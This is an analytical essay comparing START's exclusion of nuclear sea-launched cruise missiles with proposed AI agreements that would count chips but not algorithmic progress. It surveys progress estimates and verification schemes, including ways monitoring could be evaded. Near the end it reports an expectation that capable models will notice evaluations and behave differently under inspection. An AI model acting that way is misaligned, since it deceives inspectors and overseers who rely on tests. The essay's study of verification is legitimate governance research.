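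Leaving nuclear SLCMs uncounted did not lead to a large buildup. Marshal Akhromeyev had feared several thousand American missiles, but the US Navy stopped at less than half its planned number, and the Soviet Union built perhaps 100 SS-N-21s. One reason may be that launchers were scarce, since navies also needed them for conventional weapons.

Warheads in storage are a better current example of uncounted weapons. Knox estimates that by loading reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, the United States could deploy up to 3,500 warheads and Russia up to 2,832. But she notes that some analysts think Russia could deploy thousands more. That would exceed the 668-warhead gap between the two estimates, so the public evidence cannot establish which country could deploy more.

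### Whether effort moves to the unlimited weapons

The long-range cruise missile may have resulted from an earlier treaty's omissions. SALT I froze the number of ballistic missile launchers in 1972 but did not limit warheads. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 ICBMs and the United States 1,054, but the American forces had more warheads. Much of that advantage came from MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Kieninger discusses the failure to stop MIRVs in *Diverting the Arms Race*, under the heading "The MIRV Mistake".

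SALT I also left cruise missiles unlimited. According to an Arms Control Wonk article (2012), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the agreement on condition that the government fund new weapons, including cruise missiles. The proposal to develop a strategic cruise missile came in June 1972, a month after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later offered the Soviet Union a range limit on a cruise missile that did not yet exist, then pushed for a program to back up his offer. This sequence suggests that limits on other weapons shifted effort toward cruise missiles, though new engines and guidance systems might have led to the missile anyway.

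The INF Treaty of 1987 provides a clearer test because it banned missiles on land and left nearly identical ones unlimited at sea. Lewis and Postol noted that each of the three types of long-range ground-launched cruise missile it eliminated resembled a sea-launched one. The Navy bought fewer TLAM-Ns than it had planned, whereas it should have bought more if the treaty had diverted American effort to the sea. The test was short because the two sides withdrew their missiles from the sea less than four years after signing.

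SLCM-N fits the displacement theory better, because the Trump administration proposed it as an INF-compliant response to Russia's 9M729 missile. But the INF Treaty cannot have been the only reason for the program, which has continued since the United States withdrew.

### The dispute over the 9M729

In the American account of the 9M729, the unlimited missiles at sea helped Russia develop a banned one on land. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, set out this account in late 2018, when he was the most senior American intelligence official. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile with a range above 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile elsewhere, such as on ships. According to Coats, Russia took advantage of this in three steps:

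1. It flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher.
2. It flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher.
3. It combined the results to produce a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

Coats thought Russia had probably expected other cruise missiles it was legally testing at the same site to provide cover. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this two-part method helped explain why the Obama administration had not published a "smoking gun". The United States released the missile's Russian designation in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and Coats said Russia acknowledged the missile's existence only after that.

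In January 2019, Russia showed the container and launcher of its 9M729 missile to foreign officers and reporters. TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty* reported that Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky called the 9M729 a modernized version of the 9M728. He said a heavier warhead and a new guidance system had reduced its maximum range by 10 km, to 480 km, and that the missile was fueled at the factory and troops could not add more. He also said that every surface-to-surface missile launched from the Kapustin Yar test range between 2008 and 2014, apart from strategic ones, had stayed within the INF Treaty's limit. Russia accused the United States of inventing a pretext to leave the treaty and build new missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*.

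The two governments contradicted each other about how far the missile had flown from a fixed launcher. The blog post *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) argued that the United States should now say plainly whether Matveyevsky's claim about the tests was false, but predicted that it would not. The post also pointed out that Russia must have tested the Kalibr, its legal long-range SLCM, somewhere, and that the table of launches shown at the briefing left out naval missiles, so Matveyevsky's claim might not have covered them. This did not affect the American accusation, which was that the 9M729 itself had made the long flights.

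Evidence from the war in Ukraine favors the American account. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted a Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and a source who said one had flown 1,200 km, two and a half times the range Russia had declared. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended in 2019.

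Russia could legally put long-range missiles on ships but, if Coats was right, still built a banned version for use on land. That weakens the idea that governments simply move to whatever a treaty leaves open. Coats thought the ground-launched missiles were attractive because they were relatively cheap and hard to destroy, and because using them would save Russia's sea-launched missiles for other targets. Leaving sea-launched missiles unlimited did more harm by making violations harder to prove, since a long flight from a fixed launcher could be legal or illegal depending on where Russia meant to base the missile.

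### A surprise attack with a few dozen missiles

Sixty SLCMs would have made up only 1% of an American or Soviet force with 6,000 counted warheads. Yet Lewis and Postol calculated that 30 to 60 cruise missiles could threaten the bombers and ICBMs, two of the three parts of either country's strategic force.

The United States kept its nuclear bombers at only 13 bases and the former Soviet Union at only four, and one nuclear explosion could destroy every bomber at a base. Thirteen missiles, or 26 if two were aimed at each base, might therefore have destroyed the American bomber force on the ground. Another 30 to 40 could have hit the main American command centers and the airfields where command aircraft waited to take off.

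Ballistic missiles could hit the same targets, but radars and satellites would give a few minutes' warning, enough for bombers on alert to escape, while cruise missiles might arrive without warning. With its command system damaged, the United States might then be unable to launch its ICBMs before a second wave of ballistic missiles destroyed them. Three submarines could have carried enough cruise missiles for the opening attack.

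The United States had hoped to detect cruise missiles with over-the-horizon radar, which reaches far past the horizon by bouncing radio waves off the upper atmosphere. At night these radars often have to use low frequencies, with wavelengths of up to 60 meters. A Tomahawk is about 5.5 meters long, and an object so much shorter than the wave reflects very little of it. The Air Force tested the system against drones in 1988 but later gave up on using it to detect cruise missiles because the necessary improvements would have cost too much.

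General John Piotrowski, who commanded North American air defense, was less worried. He argued in 1989 that the radar had a good enough chance of detecting at least one missile in ten that Soviet planners probably could not count on surprise. His point can be put in numbers. If each of *n* missiles has an independent chance *p* of detection, the chance that all of them get through unseen is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

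If each missile has a 5% chance of being detected, an attack by 13 missiles has a 51% chance of going undetected, and an attack by 30 has a 21% chance. In a crisis the United States could have spread its bombers over as many as 75 bases, and an attack with one missile for each base would have had only a 2% chance of going undetected. This calculation overstates the chance of detection, because missiles from the same submarine might slip through the same gap, and radar operators might mistake a missile they saw for a small aircraft.

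Attackers would have had other problems. A submarine in position might have been unable to report its arrival, or to call off the attack if it thought the Americans had found it. Underwater sensors might have detected the missiles' boosters igniting. Keeping submarines permanently within range would have tied up much of the fleet, and sending them during a crisis might have taken weeks. Even a perfect attack on the United States would have left it several thousand warheads at sea on ballistic missile submarines, and one on the former Soviet Union would have left it at least several hundred.

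Lewis and Postol accepted these objections and agreed that planners might reject the attack as too risky. They still wanted both countries to improve their warning systems in peacetime, because a system improvised in a crisis could mistake civilian aircraft for missiles and cause a dangerous false alarm.

Counting the missiles would not have removed the danger, because a verified limit of 880, or even 100, would have permitted an attack with 60. Only a ban could have ruled out such an attack, and even then monitors might have missed a few illegal missiles.

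### The case that SLCMs steadied the balance

Lewis and Postol argued against the widespread view, shared by Linton Brooks, that long-range cruise missiles were stabilizing. An earlier U.S. Naval Institute article made the underlying point that having fewer weapons may reduce stability, so the total number matters less than what the weapons can do.

Suppose the United States has 6,000 counted warheads and a Soviet first strike would destroy 4,000 of them. If it also has 350 uncounted SLCMs on submarines and ships that the Soviet Union cannot find, the missiles make up only 6% of all American warheads but 15% of those that survive to retaliate, so the Soviet Union gains less by striking first.

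On this view, uncertainty about the number of missiles can also help, because a Soviet planner who did not know how many SLCMs would survive would have to allow for the highest plausible number. The Naval Submarine League emphasized that a submarine's stealth and mobility made its missiles more likely to survive than those on surface ships or aircraft.

New START's negotiators undercounted bombers for a similar reason. Knox quotes the Obama administration's explanation that "heavy bombers do not pose a first-strike threat to either side", since they are slow and normally carry no nuclear weapons. But undercounting a stabilizing weapon leaves room to expand its numbers quickly. Knox estimates that the United States could have increased the weapons at its bomber bases from 300 to 780 within weeks without exceeding the treaty's limits.

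The weak point in the case for SLCMs is that slow missiles give no warning if the target cannot detect them. Lewis and Postol added that a navy might deploy missiles meant only for retaliation in much the same places as missiles meant for a surprise attack, so the other side could not infer the navy's intentions from its patrols. SLCMs would therefore have been more stabilizing if both sides could have detected them in flight, but in 1991 neither could do so reliably.

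### When an uncounted class is harmless

The size of the counted force largely determines whether an uncounted class can be ignored. To keep the uncounted share to 10% or less, a country needs at least nine counted weapons for every uncounted one. At the declared ceiling of 880 SLCMs, that would have meant 7,920 counted warheads, more than START allowed, so the ceiling did not guarantee a small share. The 350 missiles that the US Navy actually built required only 3,150, which was within START's limit and close to START II's.

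Leaving a small share of weapons uncounted preserves the balance only if the two sides' uncounted forces are also similar, or if the possible gap between them, including errors of estimation, is too small to matter. These conditions are easier to meet when something other than the treaty restricts the weapons, as a shortage of launchers did for SLCMs. It also helps if the uncounted weapon is a poor substitute for the limited ones and easy to distinguish from them. SLCMs were a poor substitute in that ships were an expensive alternative to trucks, but the missiles closely resembled the banned ground-launched ones.

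None of these conditions protects against a weapon that can do decisive damage in small numbers. To guard against one, each side needs forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Both sides had such forces in 1991, in their ballistic missile submarines, so leaving SLCMs out of START was a tolerable risk then. The omission would have been much harder to justify beside 1,550 warheads if either navy had sent a few hundred SLCMs back to sea.

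## What algorithmic progress is and whether it can be checked

Most proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit computation, because computation needs chips and buildings that inspectors can find. But developers can also improve an AI system by finding better methods, which may need no extra machines. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and an agreement that limited only computation would not cover it.

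### Better methods and more computation

Developers train a system such as ChatGPT by having computers process a vast amount of text and adjust billions of numbers inside the system, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. Researchers call the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used in training the training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model it released in September 2025.

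More compute usually produces a more capable system. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach the same level of capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at that institute, explains that researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Training with 10²⁴ FLOP and methods three times as efficient as last year's gives about the same result as training with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and last year's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the growth of effective compute to better chips, more spending on chips and better algorithms, and conservatively estimates that together they increase it tenfold a year.

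| Change | What it does | Algorithmic progress? |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Provides more operations | No |
| Better chips | Provides more operations per dollar (about 1.5 times as many each year) | No |
| Better training methods | Reaches the same capability with fewer operations | Yes |
| More data | Uses more operations, since the computers must process it | No |
| Better data | Reaches the same capability with fewer operations | Usually counted |
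| Added tools, such as web search | Helps a finished system do more without new training | Mostly left out |

A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text, so doubling the text doubles the compute. Choosing better text can achieve the same result with less text and therefore less compute. Most measurements cannot separate better data from better algorithms, so Ho prefers the term "software progress".

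Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are a borderline case of algorithmic progress. Ho and a colleague estimated that the switch to them had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need much more computation each time someone uses them, so part of the gain comes from moving computation from training to use.

### How researchers measure it

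The simplest method is to find two models with similar test scores and compare their training compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, did this with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he calculated that Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which had come out 7.5 months earlier. The newer model also scored higher. A tenfold gain in 7.5 months is equivalent to an annual gain of

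10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40

This example also shows the method's weaknesses. The newer model was a reasoning model and cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. When Scher compared versions of the two models without the training that had taught them to reason and follow instructions, their scores were very close. A different pair of models might also have given a very different rate.

To reduce this problem, Scher looked at many models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score in a range, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives an annual rate. The weighted average of the slopes was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

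Errors easily distort such slopes because the method selects the model that used the least compute at each score, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is likely to set the trend. At one score level, Scher got a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. Ho mentions a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a competitor with similar scores, and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that monthly gain over a year would give a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

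Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single capability score *C*, and assumed that it depends on training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the amount that extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by that much and *C* stays the same, log *F* can fall by 0.297/0.168. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

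exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is the estimate of *k*, which uses only twelve models from three families, all made by Meta. Using one family alone gives a rate of 4, and using another gives 20. Scher thought this shortage of data was worse than the one in his own method.

### How fast it is

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It came from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study measured progress only in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Newer estimates range more widely.

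Some researchers have tried to reconstruct the gains from individual improvements rather than infer them from finished models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), paired each year's published training recipes with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Others have compared compute with the length of tasks models can complete, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

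| Source | What the estimate covers | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and text, in small pre-training runs | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements since 2012, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of the tasks models can complete | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores of leading models | 6× (1× to 50× across model families) |
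| Epoch AI | Ho's overall guess for all stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Cheapest model at each score | 16× or 60×, with an overall guess of 20× (2× to 200×) |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured how quickly developers match a capability that someone has already demonstrated. These developers know the capability is possible, and they can train on text written by the earlier model, a technique called distillation. In one early case, distillation kept 97% of a model's capability with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to measure how much improved methods help the leading developers.

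Most public data on compute covers pre-training, so no estimate fully captures the later stages of training, where developers have recently made many of their gains. Including those gains would make the true rate of progress higher than the pre-training figures. But developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any one time, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make its estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

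No single estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress deserves much confidence. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year at the leading companies, much faster than chips improve, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that published estimates still differed by a factor of ten in October 2026. An agreement that assumed a threefold annual gain could be badly wrong if the true gain was tenfold.

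### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues argue that estimates also differ because some improvements save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. This effect of scale matters more for an agreement than the average rate of progress does.

They compared the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that modern chatbots use, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to predict text with modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. At the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that the change of design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Most other improvements they tested saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not depend much on scale.

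This would mean that much of the apparent progress came from using more compute. By their estimate, 88% of the gains by 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes, the Transformer and a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. As developers used more compute each year, they gained more from these same two changes.

The measured rate can also depend on what researchers compare new models with. Suppose a company trains a series of larger and larger Transformers, all with the same modern improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size. Their measured efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM but does not grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

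The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues drew conclusions about runs of around 10²² FLOP, about 100,000 times larger. He also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Patel and Han's results support him on data, at least for small models. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that better text collections had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 since 2019, and better training recipes by a factor of 3.7. But they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. They also argue that many improvements in model design were valuable because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that would not show up as a saving in a small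 run.

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms raise capability only while training compute (*T*) is larger than the quality of the algorithms (*A*). If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops rising at *T*², however good the algorithms become. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop, which is that researchers short of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

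### What the proposals would count

The main verification proposals focus on computing hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, examined ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. Some were national technical means, while others required the suspected country's permission or rules about its chips.

Scher and Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, considered three goals in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their paper, inspectors would locate AI chips, verify that the chips were not doing large-scale training, and certify tests of what the finished models could do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for large-scale development and use, including ways to find hidden flaws in chips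 and account for repeated computations. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their governments.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, describes a scheme with special-purpose verification hardware inside data centers. Both sides would also build and check a separate data center, where computers could verify records without revealing private information. The report concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although verifying some would require large investments.

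Proposals of this kind can use a choke point that SLCM production lacked. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggling, stockpiling and secret military data centers could still undermine the count, especially if governments wait.

MIRI's proposals go furthest on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Barnett, who worked on the draft, describes a system in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers and track the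 production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or allows developers to train a model across scattered sites. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

| Proposal | What inspectors would watch | How it treats research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Training runs and data centers | Not one of the two violations it covers |
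| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chips, large training runs and test results | Expands monitoring as methods improve |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Large-scale development and use | Addresses rules on large-scale computing |
| Scher and colleagues, as Barnett describes the system | Chips, data centers, training runs and researchers | Restricts research that would undermine the compute threshold |

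### How long a limit on compute would last

A compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 1,000 chips would be enough two years later. They conclude that inspectors would have to monitor more computing power over time or start by monitoring a large share of it.

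If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of *n* is

*t* = ln *n* / ln *r*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and that inspectors ignore groups of fewer than 100. A secret developer could train the model unnoticed once the requirement had fallen more than a hundredfold.

| Annual gain | Years until about 100 chips are enough |
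|---|---|
| 2.1× | 6.2 |
| 3× | 4.2 |
| 10× | 2.0 |
| 60× | 1.1 |

The result is very sensitive to the disputed rate. It also assumes that a gain measured in large runs would help just as much in small ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of that gain would disappear as the runs shrank, and the threshold would last longer. If Patel and Han are right that better data helps small models most, the part of the gain that comes from better data would remain. Better chips would shorten the time in every row, because each of the 100 chips could do more.

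A separate problem is that a secret developer might not have to wait for better methods if it could distill a much stronger model, that is, train on its output. But the stronger model would first have to exist, and a ban on large training runs would make new ones less likely. A reader of Scher's post similarly argued that if distillation explains the fast catch-up rates, the consequences for governance are less dire.

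Barnett thinks algorithmic progress would eventually make it infeasible to control compute, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor a larger number of smaller machines. He therefore argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

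### Checking what researchers are working on

Inspectors have something specific to look for under a ban on training runs above a certain size, but not under a ban on improving algorithms. A researcher can develop an idea on paper, test it on a few chips that are also used for permitted research, and describe the result in a short file.

Barnett suggests that governments keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly. This could fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if a government ran a secret program. Inspectors would find it as hard to prove that a classified research program did not exist as to prove that a military base held no chips. But relatively few people can advance the leading methods, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program unnoticed.

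Interviews might therefore uncover a large organized effort, but they are a poor way to detect a single idea. They also carry a risk that Barnett does not discuss, because an interviewer who learned enough to judge whether a method was forbidden would probably know enough to use it. Inspections at an INF missile plant also risked exposing secrets, but an efficient training method is much easier to copy than a missile.

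Inspectors could estimate algorithmic progress from finished models if a country declared its training runs and allowed independent tests. They could compare training compute with test scores, much as Ho and colleagues did. These estimates would be better than today's public ones, because companies often do not publish their training compute. But the comparison would detect a new method only after a developer had used it in a declared model, so it would miss one kept secret.

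### Whether research needs large experiments

Inspectors could still see part of algorithmic research if it depended on large experiments, and there is good reason to think that some of it does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Nobody could be sure of the larger gain from the small test alone. Conversely, according to Ho, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

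In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so more research effort could make up for a shortage of compute. In the second, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were almost perfect complements, so extra effort would achieve little without more compute. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and an inspector would need to know which model is right.

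More recent evidence suggests that careful thinking can replace some experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run AI experiments, had Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. The system became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient in its use of experimental compute, but total cost rose 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain was 0.86 to 2.18, so this comparison alone does not establish an improvement. But efficiency also rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings tested.

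Small experiments can produce useful results too. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/380,000 of the compute for the DeepSeek model. A modern AI chip running at full speed, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish such a run in about three hours. Patel and Han found large gains from better data at that scale, although a developer would still have to check whether the gains carried over to a large model. They also cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated AI researchers could find many such improvements just by testing different collections of text.

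A compute limit would probably slow the search for new model designs more than the search for better data. But it would help inspectors less than this suggests, because a full-scale test of a new method is a large training run, which the agreement would already ban. The remaining experiments would be small and legal unless the agreement also restricted the research behind them, and inspectors would have to determine the purpose of each one.

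AI systems that do research would make algorithmic progress harder to check. Their research would use compute, but monitors might not be able to distinguish it from other uses of existing systems, which Barnett's proposal would allow. He notes that inspectors might have to look for forbidden kinds of work or verify that chips ran only approved models. Restrictions on human researchers would also matter much less.

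Tadepalli examined how quickly such systems might improve themselves with no additional chips or people. In his simulations, progress accelerated in 49% of cases. The rate of algorithmic efficiency gains was the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of it. He deliberately left out the compute needed for experiments, so his result only shows what might happen if experiments were not the bottleneck.

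### How quickly methods spread

An agreement among a few countries would also depend on how long a new method stayed with its inventor. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other on their capability scale. The best models had been improving by 0.55 points a year, so the gap was equivalent to about four months of progress:

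0.2 / 0.55 ≈ 0.36 years

This is evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how methods spread. Companies with similar scores may have read the same papers, hired each other's staff or found different ways to the same result. They may also have spent different amounts on compute. The public evidence does not show how often methods leak and how often others find them independently.

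DeepSeek's case is similarly ambiguous. In early 2025 it nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Ho thinks ordinary software progress makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek distilled other companies' models. He also cites an argument that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese developers have caught up with American ones.

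The distinction would matter to an agreement because a company can try to stop distillation by restricting access to its models, but it cannot stop a competitor from discovering the same idea. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off access for OpenAI employees. Many methods are also public from the start. Patel and Han used a new open training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and each recipe included the improvements publicly known at the time.

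A government has no practical way to withdraw a method once it is public. Barnett classifies the loss of control over existing chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors could in principle find a hidden chip and move it to a monitored data center, but they could not remove researchers' knowledge of a better way to train a model.

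## Whether the missile precedent applies to algorithmic progress

START limited the weapons that the two sides could count and left out nuclear SLCMs. An international agreement on AI might limit chips and leave out algorithms in the same way. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. An agreement can count AI chips.
2. It cannot check the methods that developers use on them.
3. Negotiators will therefore limit chips and leave algorithms out.
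4. Two countries with equal numbers of chips will then drift apart in what their AI systems can do.

The claims about chips and methods mostly hold. The weakest claim is that negotiators would have to leave algorithms out, because they could instead limit what finished AI systems can do. But leaving algorithms out could upset the balance much more than SLCMs ever did.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can count chips more easily than SLCMs because only a few factories make the advanced ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could track chips after they leave the factory by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none go missing. Future chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip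 that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This would fail if somebody extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

The count would also be incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements through hardware, covers specialized AI chips and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. This gap would matter more as methods improved. The survey also considers whether each technique is feasible, but not whether governments would accept it. In the SLCM talks, what the US Navy would accept mattered at least as much as what the instruments could do.

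Counting chips does not show what they are doing. A chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, much as a nuclear Tomahawk looked the same as a conventional one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data center keep a register of its chips' work. Inspectors would check the register by rerunning some of the jobs, and the data center would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

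Another suggestion is to make the two uses physically different. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during a large training run. In 1990 the Soviet Union wanted a similar rule requiring nuclear SLCMs to be distinguishable from conventional ones, but the United States refused.

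Most of these techniques need years of development. An agreement reached soon would have to rely more on people visiting data centers. Scher and Thiergart think such visits can often make up for missing technology.

### Checking methods

A detector on the deck of the *Slava* could identify the warhead inside a launch tube by its gamma rays, but a training method emits nothing that a detector could pick up. Copying a training method is enough to acquire it, whereas a spy who stole the plans for the Tomahawk would still have needed a factory to build the missile. Governments also could not withdraw a method as the US Navy withdrew its TLAM-Ns.

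Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. They are more hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews, which have a long history in arms control, but a single good idea could still go unnoticed.

Inspectors would have a better chance of measuring what a method does, by comparing a model's test results with its training compute. They would not have to learn how the method works.

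For this to work, the developer must hand over the right model. The test could run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This could confirm that the model under test is the one in use while keeping each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state, and that the science of testing AI models is still in its early stages.

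Unlike missiles, models may also behave differently when they are inspected. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more capable models to become better at noticing that they are being evaluated.

Tests also cover only the models that a country declares, but a chip count helps constrain undeclared ones. The number of chips limits how much a government can do with a secret method, just as the number of launchers limited how many hidden SLCMs a navy could use. If inspectors had an accurate count of the chips, a hidden model would have to be small or use chip time that the data center's operators could not explain.

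### Whether algorithms would have to be left out

START's history gives little support to the idea that negotiators leave out whatever they cannot verify. American officials accepted unverifiable rules that protected their bombers, and they refused SLCM limits that would have needed little inspection. The United States was also ahead in long-range SLCMs at the time. A government that believed it was ahead in algorithms would have a similar reason to say they can't be verified.

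A government short of chips would probably resist any limit on algorithmic methods. Chhabra (2025) told US senators that Chinese AI laboratories were distilling stronger models to make up for a lack of compute and stay close behind American companies.

Negotiators who wanted to include algorithms could borrow the idea behind START's rule for bombers, which assigned each one a fixed number of warheads whatever it carried. An AI agreement could assume that methods become *g* times as efficient every year, and lower the ceiling on chips to compensate. If the ceiling starts at *C*₀, after *t* years it is

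*C*ₜ = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

Suppose the ceiling starts at 900,000 chips and the agreement assumes methods improve threefold a year. The ceiling would fall to 300,000 after one year, 100,000 after two and about 33,000 after three. If the assumption were right, effective compute would stay the same. If methods improved sixfold a year, effective compute would double every year and reach eight times its original level after three years. If they improved only twofold a year, it would fall to about 30% of its original level over the same period.

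Such a rule would not require inspectors to examine methods, but it has two serious weaknesses. Chip owners would have to give up two-thirds of their expensive chips every year, including those that have nothing to do with training dangerous models. The US Navy could have made the same complaint about counting its destroyers. The rule would also treat both countries as equally efficient, so it would do nothing about a gap in efficiency between them.

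### Adding and multiplying

An uncounted SLCM added one weapon to a country's total, whereas a better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip the country has, because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

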